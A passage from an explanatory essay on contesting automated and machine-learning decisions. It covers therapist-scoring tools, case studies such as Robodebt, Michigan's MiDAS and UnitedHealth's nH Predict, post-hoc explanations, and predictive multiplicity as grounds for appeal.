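# Contesting machine-learning decisions by exposing the model's intermediate steps

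## What does it mean to contest a model's decision, and what are its intermediate steps?

Organisations use machine-learning models to score loan applicants, screen job candidates and rate employees. Contesting such a decision means claiming that it is wrong and asking the organisation to review and reverse it. If a model goes straight from raw data to a result, the person affected sees only the result and has little to argue with. Other models first produce intermediate findings that a person can read, such as labels on the sentences of a conversation, and then compute the result from them. Anyone who spots a false finding can dispute it, and correcting it may change the result.

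The idea comes from *Designing Contestability* (2017), a paper about CORE-MI (the Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing), a tool for rating psychotherapists. In it, Tad Hirsch, a professor of design, and colleagues proposed "contestability" as a design principle.

### A system that grades therapists

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling, common in addiction treatment, that helps clients resolve mixed feelings about changing their behaviour. Therapists lose the skill without regular feedback, and most get very little, because somebody has to listen to the session and classify what the therapist said. Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021), who built a later system of the same kind, estimated that it takes about three months to train a human coder, who then needs up to two hours to code a twenty-minute session.

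CORE-MI automates this work. According to a Northeastern University press article, *How good is your therapist?* (Nicodemo, 2018), Hirsch's team recorded 356 counselling sessions and extracted 300,000 statements from them. Psychologists coded each statement by how closely it followed the techniques of motivational interviewing, and the team trained a model on the coded statements. The system records a new session, transcribes it, labels the therapist's statements and issues a report. The adherence score is the ratio of behaviours that fit the method (open questions, or "reflections" that restate what the client has said) to behaviours that break with it (unsolicited advice, confrontation). A "spirit" score rates how supportive the therapist was, an empathy score rates the therapist's effort to understand the client's perspective, and a fidelity score combines these metrics with the behaviour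 counts.

Hirsch, Soma, Merced and colleagues (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, recorded 21 counsellors in mock sessions, showed them their machine-generated scores and interviewed them. The experienced counsellors tended to question scores that did not match their own sense of how the session had gone. Some participants could not work out what the measures meant, and four worried that employers would misuse the tool. The ten novices seemed willing to accept the scores because a computer's verdict looked objective to them. The paper's title, a remark by one of the therapists, arguably describes a bigger problem than the complaints do, since a novice who defers to a wrong score will never report it.

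The counsellors liked the system, and Nicodemo calls the results "overwhelmingly positive". But this is weak evidence of how therapists would react to a score that counted towards their employment, because the sessions were mock sessions, the designers ran the interviews themselves, and Hirsch and several collaborators went on to co-found Lyssn, a company that sells tools of this type. *Rate My Therapist*, a paper on an earlier system that scored only empathy, had already considered what a therapist should do when the machine seems mistaken. It defended such scoring on the grounds that most counsellors otherwise receive no evaluation and that human raters are unreliable too, but it also argued that humans should stay involved and that nobody should use the scores to punish.

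The 2017 paper went further and proposed software that would let a therapist who doubted a score trace it to the transcript passages behind it and dispute it there.

Suppose the system counts 30 statements in a therapy session that fit the method and 10 that do not, for an adherence ratio of 3. The therapist opens the list of ten and wants to challenge two of them. In one, the client had said "The court sent me here" and she had replied "This wasn't your choice to be here". The system labelled her reply a confrontation, but the coding manual gives this exchange as an example of a complex reflection, which counts in her favour, so the label is a mistake. Correcting it changes the counts to 31 and 9 and raises the ratio to about 3.4. In the other, the client had said that he did not feel able to do something, and she had answered "Sure you can". She meant to encourage him, but the manual classifies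 that reply as a confrontation, so the system applied the rule correctly and she disagrees with the rule itself. If she had seen only the ratio, she would not have found either problem or known that they need different people to settle them.

Hirsch and colleagues remarked in 2017 that a model people can read may be preferable even if it is less accurate, and they considered dropping accurate measures that nobody could understand. This was a design judgement, not an experimental finding. Making a model's steps readable can mean losing some accuracy, and somebody has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

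### Contesting, recourse and justification

People ask for explanations of automated decisions for several purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from the related purposes of recourse and justification.

Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time. In one example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have taken her to the interview stage. This advice presupposes that the rejection was correct and that the relationship is cooperative, with the applicant trusting both the model and the account she gets of it. A person who contests a decision claims that the decision already made is wrong. The relationship is then adversarial, because the organisation may have little interest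 in helping her find the error.

Recourse and a challenge also require different facts. Recourse must concern things the person can change, so telling her that she would have succeeded if she were three years younger is useless as advice. The most useful facts for a challenge are often ones she cannot change. If her application would have succeeded if only her race or age had been different, she has grounds to demand a review. Huang and Grote conclude that no single explanation can be expected to serve both purposes. An organisation that answers every complaint with advice on how to improve has therefore not addressed the complaints.

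Justification concerns whether the model as a whole is reliable, treats groups fairly, and should be used for this purpose at all. Developers and the organisation that deploys the model bear the burden of proof, and the work takes statistical expertise that an ordinary applicant does not have. A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about one person, and a model that nobody should have deployed will still get many individual cases right. Some writers use "contestability" for the whole field, including audits and public debate over a system's design. The narrower meaning, which covers only challenges to individual decisions, is more useful for judging intermediate steps because they belong to one person's case.

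Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require only that the information show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review but not to win one. Under this definition, the information doesn't have to describe the inside of the model, so a measure of how uncertain the model was about the particular case might be enough.

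Besides information, a person contesting a decision needs a way to have it reconsidered. *AI feedback does not motivate by itself*, a paper on university physical education, treats contestability as an effective right to challenge an output and have it reconsidered, without a disproportionate penalty for asking. It proposes an experiment to isolate this right. Two groups of students would get the same video replay, alternative evidence and amount of the teacher's time, so both could understand the feedback equally well. The only difference would be that a documented challenge could lead to a review in one group but not the other. Similarly, CORE-MI's transcript lets a therapist see that a label is wrong, but the therapist needs a supervisor or an employer to act on it.

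### Who is making the challenge

Two kinds of people challenge a model's output. An operator is the professional who uses it, such as a clinician reading a risk score or a caseworker reading a recommendation. A decision subject is the person the decision is about. The decision maker is the organisation accountable for the outcome.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, give the two activities separate names. "Designing for contestability" lets expert users explore a system interactively and feed corrections back to it, with the aim of better decisions. "Designing for contestation" gives decision subjects the means to appeal. This may not involve using the software at all, since they may instead need enough information to mount a challenge, or a working appeals process. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, write about expert users. They argue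 that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability for professionals who rely on decision-support systems, because it keeps them engaged with the system as they work.

The usefulness of exposed steps depends on who is contesting the decision. An operator can usually reject a faulty finding before it affects anyone, and has the training to recognise the fault. The decision subject usually contests the decision afterwards, with less expertise but with knowledge of her own case that the operator may lack, such as whether a debt was repaid or what she meant by a sentence. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 citizens who had rented out their homes and found that they wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. Showing the model's intermediate steps may help people understand a decision, but it doesn't meet the other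 two needs.

Where an operator has the final say, the decision subject has both the model's output and the operator's use of it to examine. An operator may misuse a sound recommendation or correct a bad one, so a mistake in the model's steps does not by itself prove a mistake in the decision. Huang and Grote assume full automation for simplicity, though they grant that this assumption is often unrealistic.

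CORE-MI does not fit neatly into this division. Lyons and colleagues cite Hirsch's work as a case of design for expert users, and the therapist who reads the report is an expert, but she is also the person being graded. She has the operator's training, the decision subject's stake in the outcome, and a first-hand memory of the session. Few people who receive an automated decision have all three, so success with therapists would not show that a rejected loan applicant could also contest a decision.

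### End-to-end and staged models

Write *x* for the raw input and *y* for the output. An end-to-end model computes *y* directly:

*x* → *y*

It does have internal values, often millions of them, but nobody designed them for people to read. A staged model first computes a set of readable intermediate steps, *c*, and then computes its output from them:

*x* → *c* → *y*

One part of the model, *g*, produces the findings, *c* = *g*(*x*), and another part, *h*, turns them into a decision, *y* = *h*(*c*). A person can therefore replace one value in *c* and run *h* again, as in the therapist's corrected label. This replacement is called an intervention, and an end-to-end model doesn't allow it. The split also separates two possible complaints, that *g* produced a wrong finding or that *h* turned correct findings into the wrong decision.

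Real systems often have more than one stage. The pipeline of Flemotomos and colleagues detects speech in the recording, groups the segments by speaker, converts them to words, works out which speaker is the therapist, and cuts the text into the short units that the coding manual requires. It then predicts the labels and scores. The team decided against predicting behaviour directly from the sound wave, partly so that therapists could see how a label relates to the words they had used. Having stages also allows the system to check its intermediate results. If the transcription falls below certain quality thresholds, the system withholds the report and shows an error message. But early mistakes affect later stages, so if the software swaps the two speakers, it will grade the therapist on the client's words.

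The same system predicts from the transcript both labels for single utterances and session-wide ratings, such as empathy on a scale from 1 to 5. A therapist can recompute a ratio of labels by hand, but not an empathy rating of 2. She can reread the conversation and disagree with the rating, but no list of findings adds up to it, and correcting a label may not change it. One report can therefore contain some scores that can be challenged step by step and others that are much harder to challenge this way.

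Most work on explaining models has taken another route, and leaves the end-to-end model as it is. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after the fact, and it plays no part in the computation of the output. Three methods recur in the literature:

- A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the bank would have granted the loan had the applicant earned $5,000 more.
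- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model that imitates the original in that neighbourhood.
- Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that is enough to keep the output the same in almost all cases, whatever the values of the other features.

Counterfactual explanations can still support a challenge. Huang and Grote argue that an applicant who learns he would have been hired had he been white should be able to rely on that fact, even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the job. But many counterfactuals are true at once, and the organisation chooses which to disclose. A thorough search must also test combinations of features, because changing race and sex together may flip the decision when changing either alone does not. Two suspect features therefore require three checks,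 and five require 31.

A post-hoc explanation gives the applicant nothing to correct. Suppose LIME attributes a rejection largely to an old debt, and the applicant proves that she has repaid it. The organisation can fix the debt in the input data and run the model again, but editing the explanation would not change the decision, because the model never used the explanation. In a staged model, the disputed item is something the model uses to reach its decision, or is supposed to use.

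How much a model's output depends on its intermediate steps varies with the kind of step. In a concept bottleneck model, the steps are named concepts, such as a visible feature in a medical scan, and the model computes its output from the predicted concepts alone. In an argument graph, the steps are claims for and against a conclusion, which support or attack one another, and the output follows from the strength of the claims that survive. A language model's steps are the reasoning it writes before its answer, called its chain of thought. This text is the easiest of the three to read but the least closely tied to the output, because the model can still use the original question when it answers. If *x* is the question, *c* the written reasoning and *y* the answer, the computation is closer to *y* = *h*(*x*, *c*) than to *y* = *h*(*c*), so a reader who finds a mistake in the reasoning cannot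 assume that the answer depended on it.

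## Which step was wrong in well-known disputes over automated decisions?

Courts and public inquiries have examined several automated decision systems closely enough to show where a decision can go wrong and what evidence is needed to prove it. Four of the best-known disputes concern welfare debts in Australia, unemployment-fraud findings in Michigan, home-care hours in Arkansas and teachers' performance scores in Houston. The first three systems applied rules that people had written, and Houston's was a statistical model of pupils' test scores, so none was machine learning in the usual sense. A fifth dispute, over a health insurer's tool that makes predictions from past patients' records, is still in court.

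The older cases are still useful for thinking about learned models. Those decisions also passed from an input through intermediate values to an output, and the people affected also had to work out which part to dispute. But a written rule applies to everyone in the same way, so one proven flaw can discredit thousands of decisions at once, while a learned model may be wrong about one person for reasons that do not apply to the next.

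### Robodebt: a wrong figure between input and decision

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. It began in 2015 and covered payments from the 2010–11 financial year onward. A person's entitlement depended on her income in each fortnight, but the income figure the government got from the tax office covered a whole year. According to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, the automated process averaged the annual figure into fortnightly amounts and compared them with the income she had declared. If they differed, she received a letter.

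A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on the benefit. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the calculation yields an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, though she owes nothing.

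The input in this example, her annual income, is correct, and so is the rule that reduces the benefit as earnings rise. The error is in the intermediate step, the fortnightly income. Replacing the 13 false values with zero and rerunning the rule removes the debt. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the later public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that such steady pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

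That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded that the scheme's averaging step was inaccurate and also broke the statutory rules for calculating income. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

The student could have disproved her debt with payslips, if she still had them. But a critic quoted in LSJ said the scheme had in effect moved the burden of proof from the welfare agency to the recipient, and some of the pay records in question were years old. The Commission needed far more evidence to understand how a government had come to raise debts this way, and it obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses.

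People noticed the problem long before the Commission did. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement on the inquiry's findings, accuses the previous government's ministers of dismissing or ignoring concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. This is one party's account of its opponents, but it fits the dates. The scheme started in 2015 and ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The statement puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives a narrower figure of more than 400,000 people, who had A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against them.

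### Michigan: false findings with no single faulty step

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency spent $47 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state admitted 93% of the system's findings were wrong when no human reviewed them. When the agency settled a federal lawsuit in 2017, it had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it had not finished checking. MiDAS also checked claims from the previous six years, so some of the disputed claims dated from 2007.

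These figures show that the output was unreliable, but not which step was wrong. A finding of fraud combines at least two judgements, that the agency overpaid a claimant and that the claimant knowingly misled it. A claimant who was overpaid because of an honest mistake on a form would need evidence of her intentions, while one who was not overpaid at all would need evidence of her earnings. If the agency's notice tells a claimant only that she has committed fraud, she does not know which evidence to collect.

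The claimants did not have to establish which step was wrong to stop the automatic decisions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ended them in August 2015. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) explains that the federal settlement made the reforms that followed binding.

Getting compensation took much longer. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes a second suit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which claimants filed in 2015 after the state had seized wages, tax refunds and other assets. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the class action had been filed in time, and in 2022 that the plaintiffs could recover money. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class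 Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the class had about 3,000 members, which is far fewer than the number of false findings. Eligibility depended on when the state had first taken money from a person (Michigan Public, 2022), so some people MiDAS had wrongly accused could not claim.

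The group action did make it possible to prove that the system was wrong about most of the people it accused. A single claimant might know that she had not committed fraud, but the pattern is visible only across many cases. It is strong evidence against a system even when nobody can say which of its steps failed.

### Arkansas: an unlawful change of method

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until the end of 2015, nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours of care each person should get. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide instead. The department's *Court Ordered Information* identifies the algorithm's two components as an assessment tool called ArPath and a method called Resource Utilization Groups, which groups people by the care they are expected to need.

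A person who loses hours under such a system could have three complaints. The assessor may have recorded an answer wrongly, the algorithm may have put correct answers into the wrong group, or the hours attached to the right group may be too few for anyone in it. You can't tell which happened from the number of hours alone. In one lawsuit, people with profound physical disabilities alleged that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. If that figure is right, the cause is more likely to be the hours allotted to whole groups than scattered recording mistakes, but the courts did not have to decide this.

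The plaintiffs won on procedure. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state had not given recipients adequate notice of the new way of setting hours, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas. In January 2017 seven recipients sued in state court over how the department had adopted the method. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, according to Justia's summary of the appeal, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The court also held that the recipients did not have to exhaust the department's own appeals before suing.

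On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. A week later he again had to order it to stop, and he told its lawyers to explain why it was not in contempt of court, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018) reported in *Judge*. About 8,800 people were in the programme at the time.

Recipients who wanted nurses to decide their hours again did not succeed. A federal official emailed the state that it would not get approval for "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The lawsuits could block an algorithm that the state had adopted improperly, but they did not settle how many hours any particular person should have received. To argue for a given number of hours, a recipient would still need to know what the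 assessor had recorded about her and how the method had used it.

### Houston: scores that nobody could check

From the 2011–12 to the 2015–16 school year, the Houston Independent School District judged its teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress. As an intermediate step, the model predicts pupils' test results from their earlier results. The teacher's score then depends on how far the pupils' actual results are above or below that prediction.

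A private company, SAS Institute, calculated the scores with its Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) and treated the algorithms as trade secrets. Neither the teachers nor the district could see how the company had arrived at a score or verify that it was accurate (Education Week, 2017). The district could still dismiss teachers because of their scores. Diane Ravitch, a historian of education who opposes the method, claims in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (2017) that the district dismissed 221 in one year.

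The teachers' union sued in 2014. The National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS* reports that the teachers considered the scores inaccurate and unfair, and complained that some of the tests did not match what they taught, which would be a faulty input. Another complaint, about the inference, was that teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils still learning English risked lower scores. To show that either fault had affected her own score, a teacher needed the calculation, which she could not get.

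The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas never decided whether the teachers' scores were wrong. Its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) described a tension between a company's understandable wish for secrecy and the constitutional right to due process, meaning a fair procedure before a public employer takes away someone's job. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that they had been denied such a procedure. According to Courthouse News, the problem was that teachers could not know whether an error in the program had lowered their scores.

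The parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's due process standard.

Publishing the formula would only partly have helped the teachers. A value-added model uses data from many other classes to estimate normal progress, so a teacher cannot recompute her score from her own pupils' results alone. She also needs the other classes' data, or an independent person who has access to it. The same problem arises in machine learning, where a model's decision about one person depends on what it learned from thousands of others.

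### UnitedHealth: did the prediction decide the case?

The dispute over a learned model concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. After leaving hospital, a patient may need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to forecast, among other things, how long the patient will stay. The tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a September 2026 status report in the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

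Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to deny coverage.

UnitedHealth denies this. The account in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the forecast a limited role:

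1. nH Predict estimates the patient's likely recovery, length of stay and needs after discharge.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimates to plan the discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing the case.
3. At each review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a physician. Coordinators cannot deny coverage.
4. The physician applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's own records, without relying on nH Predict.

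If this is accurate, the forecast affects when someone reviews a case but not what they decide. But HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Under that pressure, a forecast could determine the outcome even if a physician signed every denial.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the decision depended on the intermediate step. This was clear in Robodebt, where the system calculated the debt directly from the false fortnightly income. A patient who proves that nH Predict underestimated her stay has not yet shown that the denial was wrong, because UnitedHealth can reply that a physician decided independently. She also needs evidence of how people used the forecast, and that evidence is in the company's emails, targets and training materials.

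The "90% error rate" in headlines comes from the plaintiffs' complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with 9,980 denials that nobody tested. The patients who appealed may well have had stronger cases than the rest, so the figure is troubling but is not an error rate for the tool. People also often cite a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth took over the reviews and brought in the tool at about the same time, it is unclear which of the two caused the increase.

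In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the remaining question was whether the company had kept that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, whether they designed it to replace physicians, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because the magistrate judge was not persuaded that these were relevant to the contract claims. The order lets the plaintiffs investigate the tool's purpose and use,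 but does not give them enough to recompute a patient's forecast.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined the denials. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to the remaining timetable (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients in a similar dispute in California have asked a court to certify a class of 3 million over Cigna's automated denials.

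### Was seeing the faulty step enough?

Robodebt is the only one of these disputes clearly caused by a wrong intermediate value, and its error was also the easiest to understand. Anyone with an irregular income could see why averaging was unfair. That gave people a good argument, but the government was not obliged to act on it, and the scheme continued through years of objections, ending only after a court ruled against it.

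In Michigan, Arkansas and Houston, people stopped or restricted a system without first proving which step of the calculation had failed. They challenged the error rate, the lack of notice or the secrecy. They had lawyers, and in Houston also a union and expert witnesses, but not every challenge necessarily needs such help. The well-known cases probably make contesting a decision look harder than it usually is, because disputes reach the courts when simpler remedies have failed. If a caseworker corrects a wrong figure after a telephone call, there is no court judgment.

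Even if every step is correct, a tool may leave out something that matters in law. If the legal test is whether care is medically necessary, the tool may assess some conditions correctly but overlook another relevant one. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which reports recommendations from a workshop on government AI, therefore argues that people must be able to present facts that the automated process never considered.

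Group actions also work best when everyone has suffered from the same fault. The government applied one method, averaging, to hundreds of thousands of people. But a learned model may underestimate one patient's recovery time because of her age and another's because of an unusual injury, and a court could not settle both complaints by examining one forecast. This helps to explain why the case against UnitedHealth centres on whether the tool replaced the physicians, a question the patients have in common. Even if the plaintiffs win on that question, the ruling will not establish how many days of care each of them needed.

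## What evidence is enough to overturn a decision?

The Arkansas plaintiffs blocked an algorithm without proving what any one of them was owed, but someone who wants her own result reversed has to show that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) tries to define what evidence would show that. It argues that three kinds of evidence can, but that the most common post-hoc explanations cannot.

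### Two standards for a correct decision

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *r* = 1 for an applicant who would repay the loan and *r* = 0 for one who would not. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively correct" if it matches *r*, meaning the bank approves an applicant when *r* = 1 and refuses when *r* = 0. The bank sets this norm, and they take no view on whether it is good.

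The bank cannot observe *r* when it decides. It has a set of features, *x*, such as income and existing debts, and it approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold, τ. Write *p*(*x*) for the true probability that a person with those features repays. A decision is "epistemically correct" if it follows this rule:

approve if *p*(*x*) > τ, otherwise refuse

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.8 and an applicant's true probability of repayment is 0.7. Refusing her is epistemically correct, because the bank accepted this kind of risk when it set the threshold. But seven in ten such applicants would have repaid, and refusing them is normatively wrong.

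The bank does not know *p* either. It estimates *p* by applying a model to the feature values in its files, which may be out of date or belong to somebody else. A refusal can therefore be epistemically wrong because the model's estimate is inaccurate or because the data are wrong.

Both standards hold the decision maker to its own rules, so an applicant doesn't have to persuade the bank that its threshold is unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage, since most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. But this means they set aside ethical objections, such as the claim that the data reflect past discrimination. Their approach also assumes that the decision maker wants to correct its mistakes. They concede that many real disputes are adversarial, and Robodebt shows how long an organisation can ignore good evidence.

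### Why post-hoc explanations only reveal errors nearby

The case for using post-hoc explanations in a challenge is that they can expose something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on data about 1,000 German loan applicants and looked at one whom the model rejected for a loan of 1,344. According to the counterfactual explanation, it would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight, which would mean that asking for more money made this applicant a better risk. (The tree was a poor one. It was right 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.)

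It is tempting to conclude that the refusal was a mistake. The reasoning combines an explanation with an intuition about how decisions ought to work, and the paper examines three such combinations:

| Intuition | Explanation that may conflict with it | What the conflict proves if the intuition is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | Counterfactual | A decision about somebody similar, or about this person, is wrong |
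| Raising a favourable feature should not lower the probability | LIME | A probability somewhere near this person is wrong |
| Certain facts are enough to justify a decision | Anchors | A decision about somebody similar, or about this person, is wrong |

These intuitions can be wrong. A bank may rightly lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a nearly identical 17-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes come from irregular work. But even when the intuition is correct, the conflict doesn't show whether the error is in the complainant's own case.

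A counterexample adapted from theirs has a single feature, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repaying equals *x* and the threshold is 0.5, so the bank should approve people whose *x* is above 0.5. Its faulty model gives a score of 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise, so the bank approves people whose *x* is between roughly 0.25 and 0.75.

An applicant with an input value of 0.2 gets a score of 0.4, and the bank refuses her a loan. According to the counterfactual explanation, she would have scored 0.52 and got the loan if her input had been 0.26. She objects that such a small difference should not matter, and she is right, because the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26, which call for the same decision. But the mistake is the approval at 0.26, so if the bank corrected its model, it would refuse applicants at both values.

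A LIME explanation is even weaker evidence that a decision is wrong. For an applicant at *x* = 0.6, the model's score is 0.8 and falls as *x* rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would correctly show that the model has the relationship backwards. Yet the true probability and the score are both above 0.5 for everyone within 0.1 of this applicant, so all of their decisions are correct.

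For most people, most models make an error on some similar case, so proof of such an error is a reason to look further but little more. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* argues similarly that a change that flips a classifier's output does not by itself explain what could really have been different or why it would have mattered. The proofs cover only these three methods and three intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to do no better, but they have not shown this.

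### Equally good models that disagree

The first kind of evidence they do accept is predictive multiplicity, in which models that are equally accurate overall disagree about one person. Anyone who trains a model makes choices the data do not determine, including the random numbers that start the training. Different choices give different models, and researchers call the collection of good ones a Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime.

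Suppose the bank trains 20 equally good models and runs a rejected applicant through all of them. Seven would approve her and 13 would refuse. If refusal is the epistemically correct decision, 7 of the 20 models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 13 are wrong. Nobody knows which, but at least 7 must be wrong in either case:

estimated lower bound = min(7/20, 13/20) = 0.35

The 20 models therefore suggest that the bank's way of building models gets this applicant wrong at least 35% of the time. With so few models, this estimate tends to be too low, since the sample may miss rare models that give a different decision.

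The 35% figure describes what happens when the bank draws a model at random. It is not the chance that her refusal is wrong, because her refusal came from one particular model. The bound can never exceed 0.5, so it cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It would also be 0.35 if 13 models approved her and 7 refused, although she would then have a much better argument, so the bank should tell her the split as well as the bound. If all 20 models make the same mistake, the bound is zero even though the decision is wrong.

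The bank could also dispute the assumptions behind the result. The feature values in the file must be free of measurement error, and the bank must have no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. Someone must also draw the models at random from the plausible ones without looking at the applicant's data, or each side could pick models that suit it. Finally, someone must choose how much the models' errors can differ before they no longer count as "equally good", and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that this limit depends on the application.

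How often models disagree varies widely. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Models whose error was within 1% of a baseline gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement among alternatives they built to RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Their 78 similarly accurate models all agreed about nearly 70% of the people released in 2019 on whom they were tested, and most of the others were close to the threshold. These models may have disagreed less because they also had to meet fairness conditions and could not raise anyone's risk for making progress in rehabilitation.

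Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity as evidence that can be enough for reversal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that a person whom an equally accurate model would approve "may have grounds to question" the decision. The weaker claim seems closer to what the bound supports. Multiplicity is a good reason to review a refusal, but reversing the refusal without other evidence requires a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

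Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because nobody has to ask for it. Compared with their ordinary scoring models, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but it raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. That may be acceptable when the alternative is keeping someone in prison on a doubtful prediction. It would be a bad rule in a hospital, where using the lowest risk estimate could leave a sick patient untreated. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, instead proposes requiring all the models to agree, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) suggests that users could abstain from a prediction when models conflict.

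### Wrong data and missing facts

The second kind of evidence shows that a feature value was incorrect. Suppose the bank's file contains a court judgment against another person with the same name. The applicant proves that the judgment isn't hers, the bank runs the model again without it, and the refusal becomes an approval. If the model is epistemically correct, the original refusal must have been wrong. The bank could reject that premise, but doing so would cast doubt on the model it uses for everyone.

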